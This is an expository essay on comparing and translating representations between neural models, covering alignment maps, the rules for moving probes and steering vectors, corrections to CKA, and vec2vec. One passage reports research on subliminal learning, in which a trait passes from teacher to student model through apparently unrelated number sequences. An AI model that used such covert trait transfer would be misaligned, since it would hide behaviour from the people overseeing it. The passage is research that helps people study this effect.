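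The best rotation, or orthogonal Procrustes solution, comes from the same matrix C. A singular value decomposition factors C into UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions at right angles to one another and Σ stretches along the axes. Dropping Σ gives the rotation Q = UVᵀ. Because a rotation doesn't change the length of h_A, minimizing the squared error means maximizing the sum of the dot products of h_B with Q h_A, which UVᵀ does.

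For example, suppose A places four texts at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and B places them at (0, 2), (0, −2), (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). B's space is A's turned by 90 degrees and then stretched. C has the rows (0, −1) and (4, 0), and G is twice the identity. With α = 0, ridge regression gives the matrix with rows (0, −0.5) and (2, 0), which reproduces B's points exactly. With α = 2, every entry is half as large. The Procrustes solution has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a turn by 90 degrees without the stretch. It sends the first text to (0, 1), which is in the right direction but half the correct length.

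When the two models have different numbers of dimensions, the Procrustes map preserves lengths and angles only within the directions it matches. Any linear map from the smaller Gemma, which has 2,304 dimensions, can fill at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584. Chen and colleagues suggest that this limit partly explains why a whole sparse autoencoder did worse when they moved it from the smaller Gemma to the larger one without further training. The share of variation it failed to reproduce rose from 21% to 42%.

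### Comparing with anchors instead

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting a map. They choose a set of anchors, which are items that both models have processed, and describe every other item by its cosine similarity to each anchor:

r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(a₁)), cos(h(x), h(a₂)), …, cos(h(x), h(aₖ))).

With 300 anchors, every item becomes a list of 300 cosines, whatever the width of the model. If one model's space is a rotated or uniformly rescaled version of the other's, the lists are identical, because neither change affects a cosine. Shifting all the vectors does change the cosines, so the method works best when each model's vectors are centred on zero.

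Moschella and colleagues tried this on FastText and Word2Vec, two older models that give each English word one vector. When they compared the models' original vectors directly, a search among about 20,000 words never found the right match. With 300 random anchors, the closest match to a word in the other model was nearly always the word itself, though the two lists of its ten nearest neighbours shared only about five words. A classifier trained on one model's relative representations can also be applied to another's without retraining. The anchors can even be translations of each other, such as Amazon reviews in two languages.

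Relative representations avoid a fitted map but still need paired examples, which serve as the anchors. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) presents them as one of several ways of using a known correspondence between items. The method also requires a closer relation between the spaces than a fitted linear map does. For example, with anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), an item at (0.6, 0.8) has the relative representation (0.6, 0.8), which consists of its cosines with the two anchors. If another model doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, the item moves to (1.2, 0.4) and its relative representation becomes about (0.95, 0.32). Ridge regression could easily fit this stretch, but the relative representations no longer match because the stretch changes the cosines.

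*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) proposes a measure that can handle stretching. The whitened inner product of an item's vector h and an anchor's vector a is usually defined as hᵀ K⁻¹ a, where K is the covariance matrix of the model's vectors, which describes how much they vary in each direction. If a matrix M transforms the space, K becomes M K Mᵀ, and the changes cancel in the product. In the example, let K be the identity in the first model. In the second it is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.25, and the item's products with the two anchors are 1.2 × 2 / 4 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.8, as before. K must be estimated from enough items to be invertible.

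Relative representations suit searching and probing better than steering. A list of similarities works as well as any other vector as input to a probe, but the target model cannot continue its computation from that list. A steering vector therefore needs a map into the target model's own space.

### Two rules for moving a tool

Steering vectors and probes need different rules under a linear map, and a short derivation shows why. Suppose that h_B = M h_A and that M is invertible. In A, a steering vector v moves the activation from h_A to h_A + v. The corresponding activation in B moves from M h_A to

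M(h_A + v) = M h_A + M v,

so the steering vector to use in B is Mv. If the map also adds a constant b, the constant is there both before and after the push and cancels out. Chen and colleagues and Sadeghi and Becker therefore leave it out. Bello and colleagues transfer Mv + b instead, which seems to be a mistake. It adds the same push to every transferred vector, whatever the concept, and reversing v no longer reverses the result. How much harm this does depends on the length of b compared with Mv.

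A probe w should give the same score in B as in A. Since h_A = M⁻¹ h_B, the score in A is

w·h_A = w·(M⁻¹ h_B) = ((M⁻¹)ᵀ w)·h_B,

so the probe to use in B is (M⁻¹)ᵀ w, the inverse transpose of M times w.

For example, suppose M = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the probe and steering vector are both (1, 1) in A. In B, the steering vector becomes (2, 0.5) and the probe becomes (0.5, 2). An activation at (1, −1) in A scores 1 − 1 = 0. It maps to (2, −0.5) in B, where the correct probe also gives 0.5 × 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Mapping the probe with the rule for steering vectors would instead give (2, 0.5) and a score of 4 − 0.25 = 3.75, so a text exactly on the dividing line of A's probe would look like a clear positive in B.

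The opposite mistake, applying the probe's rule to the steering vector, spoils steering. Adding (0.5, 2) in B has the same effect as adding (0.25, 4) in A, which pushes almost entirely along the second axis. When each tool follows its own rule, the steering vector raises the probe's score by the same amount in both models: 1 + 1 = 2 in A, and 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 in B.

The rules for steering vectors and probes are the same when the map is a rotation Q, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so (Q⁻¹)ᵀ = Q. If the map also multiplies all lengths by c, the steering vector v becomes cQv and the probe w becomes Qw/c. Both rules still rotate a vector in the same way, so confusing them would change only the size of the probe's score or of the steering vector.

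The choice therefore matters more when the map stretches the space more unevenly. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes by the steering rule, the probes performed close to chance in every pair with Gemma as the target, though they worked fairly well in other pairs. But Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found that a rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map between language models. They moved vectors for single words, each pointing in the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. These vectors follow the probe rule, because each one converts a push into a change in the word's score. The map would preserve the angles between them only if it were close to a rotation, apart from overall scale, on the directions they span. The two findings are compatible, since a map can be close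 to a rotation on some directions and stretch others severely.

M has no inverse when the two models have different numbers of dimensions. The solution is to fit a second map N in the reverse direction, so that h_A ≈ N h_B + c. The score in A is then approximately

w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀ w)·h_B + w·c,

and the transferred probe is Nᵀw. The last term shifts all scores equally and so leaves AUROC unchanged. If the relation is exact and invertible, N equals M⁻¹ and this is the same rule as before.

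With real data, maps fitted separately in each direction do not undo each other, even when the two models have the same number of dimensions. Suppose each model had only one number per text, with variance 1 in both models and a correlation of 0.7 between them. Ordinary least squares would give a slope of 0.7 in both directions, so mapping a value to the other model and back would shrink it to 0.49 of its size. Chen and colleagues reduce this effect by training the two maps together with a penalty for round-trip errors, while Sadeghi and Becker fit them separately. Separate fitting makes sense for a probe built for model A, because regressing A's activations on B's gives the best linear estimate of the score that A's probe would have given.

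### When a fitted map can carry a tool

A linear map can transfer a probe between two models only if both encode the concept linearly. Suppose model A stores a concept in one coordinate, while model B places the positive examples at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the negative ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups in B, so no linear map can produce a working probe there, even though B contains the information. Chen and colleagues doubt that every feature is a direction or that all good models share every feature. Their view requires only that enough features are both directions and shared.

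The texts used to fit the map have to cover the concept being transferred. If none of them contains an insult, for example, the activations may hardly vary along the direction for insults, and then the data will not determine where the map should send that direction. The ridge penalty then shrinks that part of the map towards zero. Sadeghi and Becker's maps reproduced 48% to 70% of the variation in the target's activations on new neutral texts, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Bello and colleagues try to match the fitting texts to each model's training and add chat conversations for models trained as assistants. Fitting on texts about the concept would improve coverage, but a successful transfer would then be weaker evidence that the two models correspond in general.

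The map also has to connect suitable layers. Bello and colleagues choose layers at similar relative depths. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in the smaller model and take the layer in the larger one with the highest SVCCA score. These methods can pick different layers. In the two Pythia models, a layer halfway up the smaller model had its highest SVCCA score with a layer only a third of the way up the larger. A high score shows that the layers are linearly related, but not that both are good places to steer. So for their test on refusing harmful requests, Bello and colleagues first looked for layers where steering worked in each model, then fitted a map between them.

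Finally, the map has to keep the directions that matter for the tool, even if the activations vary little along them. Both fitting methods minimise the total squared error, so they give most weight to the directions with the largest variation. Ridge regression also shrinks the weakest directions the most. If the squared activations along a principal direction in A sum to s, the penalty multiplies that part of the map by s/(s + α). With α = 100, a direction with s = 10,000 keeps 99% of its strength, but one with s = 1 keeps only 1%. A map could lose a concept that accounts for 1% of the variation and still reproduce the other 99%. Conversely, Sadeghi and Becker's probes kept most of their performance although the maps fitted the concept texts poorly. The overall fit is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular tool will work on the other model.

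## The view that only part of the structure is shared

Sceptics accept that separately trained models have something in common, but they think the usual similarity scores exaggerate it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić make the most detailed case in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They show that CKA and related scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. After they correct for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappears, but agreement about which items are near each other remains. They therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge only on shared neighbourhoods.

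Gröger and colleagues describe their Aristotelian hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. Two spaces with the same distances between points also have the same neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not the other way round.

### How unrelated models come to look alike

If the vectors of models A and B are independent random numbers, every entry of A's vectors still has a small accidental covariance with every entry of B's. With n items, the square of each covariance averages 1/(n − 1), so the squares add up to about d_A d_B/(n − 1), where d_A and d_B are the two models' widths (the number of entries per vector). After CKA's normalisation, two unrelated models of equal width d score about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, random vectors of 1,024 entries would score about 0.5, and vectors of 4,096 entries about 0.8.

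Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so the inflation is smaller than for random numbers, but it does not disappear. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models that differed in width but not in design or training, using the same 1,024 images, and found that the chance level of CKA rose with width (a correlation of 0.88).

CKA can also overstate the similarity of models that do share some structure. It compares the two models' tables of dot products between items. When the vectors have very many dimensions and there are few items, each item's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with the others. Both tables are then nearly diagonal and look alike, so CKA approaches 1 even if its true value is 0.25.

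Neighbour scores have a much lower chance level. If two models are unrelated, their lists of k neighbours for an item are random draws from the other n − 1 items, so on average the lists share a fraction k/(n − 1) of their neighbours. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, this is about 0.01, regardless of the models' widths.

Searching over layers for the best match also inflates scores. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. The highest of 144 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,024 is about 3.2 above. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is weaker, but deeper models still have more chances at a high score. Deeper models are usually wider too, so both effects raise scores more for larger models, which could produce a trend that looks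 like convergence.

### The correction, and what survives it

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by breaking the link between the two models' items. For a vision model and a language model, the steps are:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image now goes with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all layers, recompute every score and again keep the highest.
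3. Repeat this 500 times. Put the 500 results and T in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold c.
4. Report (T − c)/(1 − c), or 0 if T is below c.

For example, if T is 0.60 and c is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20. Perfect agreement still scores 1. Shuffling destroys the correspondence between items but leaves each model's space unchanged, including its width and clusters. The second step also repeats the search over layers, so the threshold includes the advantage gained by searching. In tests on random data, correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the highest result left some of the inflation.

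Gröger and colleagues applied this to Huh and colleagues' comparison, using 12 language models, 17 vision models and 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They measured how strongly each score rose with the language model's capability across the 204 pairs of models (48 for the rotation score).

| Score | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
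| CKA without self-similarities | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit of the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The contrast in trend is clear, although 0.45 and 0.39 are not obviously zero. All 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both the global and local scores. Vision and language models therefore share some global geometry, but the corrected scores show little sign that they share more of it as the language models improve. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast when they replaced the pictures with videos, provided that the video model was large enough.

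Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend in CKA because of how it treats the highest score over layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. A correction of this kind can hide a real similarity. Suppose, for example, that one pair of layers scores 0.5, entirely by chance, and another scores 0.6, of which chance accounts for only 0.1. Shuffling gives a highest score of about 0.5, from the first pair, so the corrected result is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Correcting the second pair by itself would give (0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.56.

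The second row of the table makes this reply plausible. Leaving out each item's similarity to itself already removes most of the inflation from width, yet the correction still took the correlation from 0.65 to −0.01, so much of that drop probably comes from how the correction treats the best layer pair. It is hard to tell from these figures whether the correction removed an artefact or a real trend. Choosing the layers in advance, for instance by relative depth, would avoid the problem. So far, Gröger and colleagues have shown that the older evidence for global convergence is weak, but they have not shown that there is no such convergence.

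### Shared neighbours without shared distances

Suppose four items lie at 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6 in model A, and at 1, 2, 4 and 8 in model B. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so a search for an item's closest match would return the same result in either.

A linear map does much worse. The line through the first two items sends a position x in A to 1 + (x − 1)/1.1 in B, which puts the fourth item at about 4.3 instead of 8. Fitting the line to all four items helps, but each is still off by 0.5 to 0.8. Steering has a similar problem. Moving from the second item to the third takes a push of 1.2 in A and 2 in B, while moving from the third to the fourth takes 1.3 in A and 4 in B. No single vector in B corresponds to a push of about 1.25 in A.

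A probe would work better here, because the items keep their order and a line can still divide any two of them. But shared neighbours don't guarantee that the order is kept, as the earlier example of three pairs of near-duplicates showed.

Gröger and colleagues tested how well models agree on the distances between items. They used a version of CKA that replaces each dot product with exp(−D²/2s²), where D is the distance between two items and s sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. At s = 0.1, the corrected scores were close to zero, and most pairs of models scored no better than chance. They concluded that models agree on which items are close but not on how close they are.

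This test seems weak. At s = 0.1, two items half a unit apart have a similarity of exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004. If typical distances are about that large, the table has ones on the diagonal and values near zero everywhere else, so the test could not detect any agreement about distances. At larger values of s, the models did agree more than chance, but the agreement stopped growing with capability.

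*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test. Earlier comparisons changed two things at once, because neighbour scores are local and ignore the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global score, built from minimum spanning trees, that also ignores the size of distances.

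A minimum spanning tree connects all the items without loops, using the smallest total length of links. Building it means going through the pairs from closest to farthest and adding a link whenever it joins two groups that are not yet connected. With n items, the tree has n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. In the four-item example, both trees link the first item to the second, the second to the third and the third to the fourth, so the score is 1.

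After the same correction by shuffling, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods to a structure that spans the whole space. But the pairs that scored high on shared links were almost exactly those that scored high on shared neighbours (rank correlation 0.968), and Shi et al. found that the tree score mostly repeats the overlap in single nearest neighbours.

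This is to be expected, because the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. That link is the first that can connect the item to anything. At least half of the tree's links connect an item to its nearest neighbour, and in the four-item example all of them do. The tree score is therefore poor evidence of shared structure beyond neighbourhoods. You and colleagues acknowledge that it captures only one kind of global structure.

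Their results on distances are more informative. They kept the shared links, divided each link's length by a typical distance in the same model, and weighted each link by how well its relative lengths in the two models agreed. The weight is r, r¹⁰ or r¹⁰⁰, depending on how strict the test is, where r is the shorter relative length divided by the longer. A link with r = 0.9 counts as 0.9, 0.35 or almost nothing.

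| Weight of a shared link | Shared neighbours: score kept | Shared tree links: score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (distances ignored) | 100% | 100% |
| r | 86% | 83% |
| r¹⁰ | 39% | 35% |
| r¹⁰⁰ | 6% | 5% |

Some fall is inevitable, because stricter weights can only lower the score. You and colleagues therefore also checked whether scores still rose with model size. Within families of language models, the rank correlation between size and shared neighbours averaged 0.91 when distances were ignored. It fell to 0.74, 0.38 and 0.27 with the three weights. Larger models thus agree more on which items are neighbours, but this trend is much less consistent for the distances between them. The strictest weights may also lower the correlation by adding noise, since they count only the few links that happen to match almost exactly.

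The row for r can be read more favourably. If the score keeps 86% of its value, the relative lengths of shared links typically differ by only about 15%, which may be close enough for some tools. But distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar to one another, so a match within 15% may not mean much. The results fit models that share their neighbourhoods and a rough version of their distances better than they fit models that differ only by a rotation.

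### Vision with language, or language with language

Gröger et al. and You et al. reached different conclusions because they measured different things. Both used the same 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, the same pictures and the same correction. Neither compared language models with each other in these experiments, though that comparison matters most for moving a probe or a steering vector.

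Models of the same modality have more in common than models of different modalities. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that vision and language models agree substantially less with each other than models of the same modality do. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), models of different modalities agree nearly as well as models of the same modality on coarse categories, but less well on the order of items within a category. Richer captions raised the agreement, but the gain levelled off long before the longest captions, and agreement stayed below that of models of the same modality. An image and its caption contain different information, whereas two language models can read the same text.

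Comparisons between a language model and a vision model therefore tend to understate how much structure two language models share. Murphy and Brostow provide some support for this in their study of how language models from different families represent single words. A version of CKA corrected for the inflation from width gave the same ranking of agreement between families as the neighbour score, across depths and model sizes. The choice between a global and a local score therefore mattered little, at least for those word vectors.

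But some language models are more alike than others. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compared 23 models from eight families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and found that their CKA scores varied widely. Pairs from the same family tended to score higher, and Google's Gemma models were generally less similar to the others. Scores measured on Wikipedia articles agreed relatively poorly with scores measured on school mathematics problems, so a pair of models can look similar on one kind of text and less so on another.

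Even the neighbourhoods may be less shared than the early experiments implied. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that, for a fixed number of neighbours, vision and language models agree on fewer of them as the collection grows. For a picture of a bird, the ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 pictures are the closest 1%, and may be the other pictures of birds. Among a million, they are the closest 0.001%, and the two models must make the same fine distinctions to agree on them. Retrieval tools usually search large collections, so a score measured on 1,000 items overstates how similar the two models' search results would be.

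It is also uncertain whether the trend continues in newer models. *Back into Plato's Cave* finds that recent language models' agreement with vision models levels off as their scores on reasoning tests rise. Herbst and colleagues find that the trend does continue, as long as the captions are clean and informative. Caption quality may explain part of this disagreement, in which case the leveling off could reflect a limit of the test data rather than of the models.

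### Parts of a direction that belong to one model

Similarity scores give little information about what a direction does when someone adds it to a model's activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from an effect called subliminal learning. In one example, researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove any output that alludes to cats and train a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model.

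Blank and colleagues trace the effect to a steering vector. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and training on the numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Students also picked up random vectors, which had no recognisable meaning, from teachers steered with them. Adding almost any vector to a model therefore seems to leave a trace in what it writes, even when the text has nothing to do with the vector's meaning.

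On this view, a steering vector has two kinds of effect. Some would be the same in any model, such as more talk about cats. Others depend on arbitrary details of the particular model, such as which numbers become slightly more likely. A student built from the same model can learn the vector from these model-specific effects, but a student built from a different model cannot.

They tested this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, another openly available model. For each of ten traits (four favourite animals and six emotions), they built a separate steering vector in each model. They then steered each model with its own vector and measured whether this helped it predict text that one of the two models had written with the same trait.

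Steering a model reliably helped it predict its own text. But steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, and made no difference to how well it predicted Qwen's ordinary sentences about the trait. When both models were versions of OLMo-3, one of them trained for longer reasoning, steering helped in every case.

The result for numbers is good evidence that part of a steering vector's effect is specific to a model or its family. It does not show that steering vectors can't be transferred, because Blank and colleagues did not use an alignment map to transfer any vector between models. A transferred vector could still produce the intended behaviour, but with different side effects. The result for ordinary sentences is harder to reconcile with a shared meaning. If both vectors stood for a love of cats, steering OLMo should have made Qwen's sentences about cats easier to predict.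 Differences in style between the two models, or a badly chosen steering strength, might explain why it didn't.

### Whether similar vectors have the same content

Landau and Keren (2026) object on philosophical grounds in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They argue that even if two models' activations had identical geometry, this would not establish what the activations represent, let alone that both models represent reality.

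The argument draws on the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about mental representation. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes an error. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if that is what it represents, there was no error. Correlation alone is not enough to determine which of the two the state represents.

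CKA and neighbour scores only compare patterns of similarity, so they can't show what a model represents either. If two models both react to dogs and to badly lit horses, their activations will match whether they represent "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse".

Teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories, ties what a state represents to its function. A state represents dogs if its function is to help the animal respond to dogs. In the classical versions, this function comes from evolution, which would exclude language models. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's version, in which functions can also come from learning and from feedback on success and failure. In this version, what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. To find out what an activation represents, researchers would have to study its role in particular tasks, not only compare it with another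 model's activations.

A defender of convergence can accept most of this. Landau and Keren allow for a weaker reading of the Platonic hypothesis, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. That reading doesn't explain what makes an activation be about dogs, but it is enough to predict that tools will transfer. Their objection applies to the stronger claim that convergence reveals the structure of reality. They also cite Gröger and colleagues as showing that many reported alignment effects disappeared after correction. This slightly overstates the result, because the similarity between models remained significant and mainly its growth disappeared.

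A probe can transfer well between models without detecting the property it was built to detect. Suppose a probe for true statements actually responds to statements that sound like an encyclopaedia. If the target model also represents that style, the probe will work there too and make the same mistakes. A high AUROC on both models would not reveal the problem if most of the true statements in the test happened to be written in that style. Developers would need to test the probe on both models with examples whose style doesn't match their truth, such as false statements written like an encyclopaedia.

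## Searching and matching across embedding models, with and without shared examples

A company that replaces its embedding model normally has to run its whole archive through the new one. For hundreds of millions of documents, this takes days on specialised hardware. With an alignment map, the company could postpone this work by translating each new query into the old model's space and searching the old vectors with the result. Paired examples are easy to get here because the company already stores the old vectors and only has to run a sample of the documents through the new model.

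Someone who has only vectors from an unknown model, and not the documents they encode, can't pair them with another model's vectors for the same text. If they can still find a map between the two models' spaces, those spaces must have very similar shapes.

### Searching an old archive with a new model

*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) reports that fitted maps worked very well in a simulated upgrade from MiniLM to MPNet, two widely used embedding models, with a million stored vectors and 20,000 paired documents. With a rotation as the map, the top ten results for a translated query included 95% to 97% of the ten documents that the new model would have ranked highest. With a small neural network, they included 98% to 99%, and still over 97% with only 5,000 pairs. The share fell to 59% with the rotation and 72% with the network when the old vectors came from GloVe, an older method that gives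 each word a fixed vector.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Bill Falls* that such maps usually do much worse. They measured recall, here the share of documents judged relevant to a query that appear in the first ten results. Most of their tests used a million web passages and real search queries. Across 14 pairs of models, a rotation fitted on 10,000 paired documents kept a median of 60% of the new model's recall (range 6% to 98%).

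They also argue that a map should be compared with the old model rather than the new one. The company could keep using the old model until the new index is ready, so a map is worth having only if it beats the old model. The table gives recall for some of their pairs, taking the best result from five kinds of map.

| Old and new model | Old model throughout | New model throughout | New queries mapped to old vectors |
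|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, bge-m3 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| MiniLM, bge-base | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| bge-small, bge-base | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| bge-base, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| bge-base, e5-base | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

On 14 of 15 model pairs, every map did worse than the old model. On the remaining pair, two Qwen models from the same family, the best map beat the old model by only 0.004. Even a map that keeps 95% of the new model's recall can be useless, because the old models already reached 92% to 99% of that recall.

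The two studies are hard to reconcile. A faulty implementation probably doesn't explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues' rotation reached 98% of the new model's recall on a pair of models for computer code. The tasks also differed. Vejendla's queries were themselves documents, similar to those used to fit the map, while Zhao and colleagues searched for passages that answer a question. But Zhao and colleagues also tried fitting the maps on queries, and this did not close the gap.

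There are also reasons to doubt the higher figures. Vejendla's maps try to reproduce the vector that the old model would have given the query, so even a perfect map would return the old model's results rather than the new model's. When Zhao and colleagues used MiniLM as the old model on web passages, its first fifty results contained only 71% to 81% of the new model's first ten. A map could find over 95% of the new model's first ten within ten results only if MiniLM and MPNet agreed far more closely than any of these pairs did. Vejendla also reports that queries found 59% to 72% of the right documents without any map. But MiniLM's vectors have 384 entries and MPNet's have 768, so the two cannot be compared directly, and Vejendla does not explain how this search worked. Zhao and colleagues' results therefore deserve more weight.

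These results suggest that a fitted linear map is not enough, at least for search. A nonlinear map did not help much. The neural network started from the linear fit and ended up within 0.025 of the linear map's recall, so the shortfall does not come from restricting the map to a matrix. But a rotation was often too restrictive. Between MiniLM and e5-base, it kept 6% of the new model's recall, while a linear map with an added constant kept 64%.

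CKA predicted the quality of the maps only under narrow conditions. Among ten model pairs tested on web passages, it correlated with the recall of the mapped queries at 0.75, but the correlation fell to −0.19 when Zhao and colleagues added the pairs tested on code. MiniLM and a code model had a CKA of 0.39, yet the rotation between them kept 86% of the new model's recall, perhaps because the code collection was small (about 46,000 items). A CKA score is therefore not a good reason to trust a map or rule it out.

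A map may still be worthwhile if the old model is no longer available, for example because its provider has withdrawn it. Without a map, the company could not search the archive until it had re-encoded the documents. With one, it could search immediately at 60% of the new model's recall. The company can still train a map if it has kept the documents, because it can pair the stored vectors, which are the old model's outputs, with the new model's vectors for the same documents. Vejendla's suggestion that a map cannot be trained in this situation therefore seems too pessimistic.

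If the old model is available, a better method works without a map. The old model picks the fifty best candidates for each query, and the new model encodes and reranks them. For most pairs tested on web passages, recall was at most 0.004 below the new model's. The largest loss was 0.012, with MiniLM as the old model and Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the new one. The method works because the old model only has to place the relevant passages somewhere in its top fifty. This fits the sceptical view well, since the two models need to agree only roughly on what is near the query. The passages still have to be re-encoded, though. After about 7,000 different queries, the new model had encoded roughly a quarter of the million passages, and the company would have to encode the rest before it could retire the old index. Encoding fifty candidates also added 31 to 187 milliseconds to a query on one graphics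 card.

Developers could instead train the new model to stay compatible, by adding a penalty when its vectors drift too far from the old model's or can no longer be mapped to them. Vejendla objects that this restricts the new model for the sake of convenience and could make it worse, but does not measure how much worse. Compatibility training also cannot help someone who wants to connect two finished models. If it succeeds, that is not evidence that models become alike on their own, because the developers trained them to be alike.

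### How vec2vec learns without pairs

Jha and colleagues consider someone who has a large set of vectors from an unknown model but cannot run it. This person knows only that the vectors represent texts in, say, English, and wants to translate them into the space of a second model, which they can run on any text.

Vec2vec does this with several small neural networks. For each model there is an input adapter, A₁ or A₂, which takes the model's vectors into a shared space, and an output adapter, B₁ or B₂, which takes them back out. A shared network T, the backbone, sits between the adapters. A vector x from model 1 becomes

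F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

in the space of model 2, and F₂ translates in the other direction. Using model 1's own output adapter gives R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x))), which should return x unchanged.

Without pairs, training cannot compare a translation with the correct answer, so it relies on four indirect requirements. The earlier example of three clumps can show what each requirement contributes. Recipes are 3 units from football reports, football reports are 4 from contracts, and recipes are 5 from contracts.

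- The adversarial loss uses additional networks, called discriminators, that learn to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones. Training the translator to make this harder rules out translations that land where the second model never places a text. Two further discriminators do the same in the shared space. But if the clumps have the same size and shape, a translator could send recipes to the football clump and football reports to the recipe clump, and the output as a whole would still look right.
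- The reconstruction loss, ‖R₁(x) − x‖², rules out a shared space that loses information, for example by giving all recipes the same vector.
- The cycle-consistency loss, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², rules out translations that cannot be undone. It does not rule out the swap, because F₂ can swap the two clumps back.
- The pairwise-similarity loss, (xᵢ·xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ)·F₁(xⱼ))², compares the similarity of two texts before and after translation. This rules out the swap, which would put recipes 4 units from contracts instead of 5.

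Jha and colleagues print a slightly different formula for the last loss, which compares the similarities among one sample of texts with those among translations of the other sample. That comparison would make sense only if the two samples were paired, so the formula is probably a misprint for the version above.

The pairwise loss also assumes that the two models' embeddings have similar geometry, as the Platonic view predicts. A map that kept every dot product exactly would be a rotation, so this loss pushes vec2vec towards a rotation even though its networks can compute nonlinear maps. Vec2vec should therefore work best where the assumption holds.

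### Which models vec2vec can translate between

For the main experiment, Jha and colleagues took 64-token passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. One model embedded a million passages and the other a different million, so no text appeared in both training sets. The researchers then translated the first model's vectors for new texts and checked whether the closest of 8,192 vectors from the second model belonged to the same text. Top-1 accuracy is the share of correct matches.

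They tested all pairs of five embedding models, in both directions. Three of the models, gte, e5 and Stella, were built from the pretrained network BERT, while gtr was built from T5 and Granite from RoBERTa. The pairs that share BERT are a poor test, because their vectors match almost perfectly even without translation. The table gives the range of top-1 accuracy for pairs that share BERT and pairs that don't, including tests of the same trained translators on 800 tweets and 8,192 medical records.

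| Texts | Same backbone, untranslated | Same backbone, vec2vec | Different backbones, untranslated | Different backbones, vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Tweets | 0.89–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.00 | 0.53–1.00 |
| Medical records | 0.59–1.00 | 0.46–1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01–0.60 |

On Natural Questions, when the two models had different backbones, the correct text had an average rank between 1.02 and 2.88 after translation, compared with about 4,100 without it. Jha and colleagues also tried standard algorithms for matching two sets of points, and gave them an easier task in which both sets came from the same texts. These algorithms found essentially no correct matches between models with different backbones. The two spaces therefore share enough structure to be translated without paired examples, as the strong hypothesis predicts, but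 finding the translation is difficult.

On medical records, vec2vec was much less accurate. For half of the 14 translations between different backbones, top-1 accuracy was 0.12 or lower. For four of the six translations between BERT models, vec2vec did worse than using the untranslated vectors. From gte to e5, for example, accuracy fell from 0.98 without translation to 0.54 with it.

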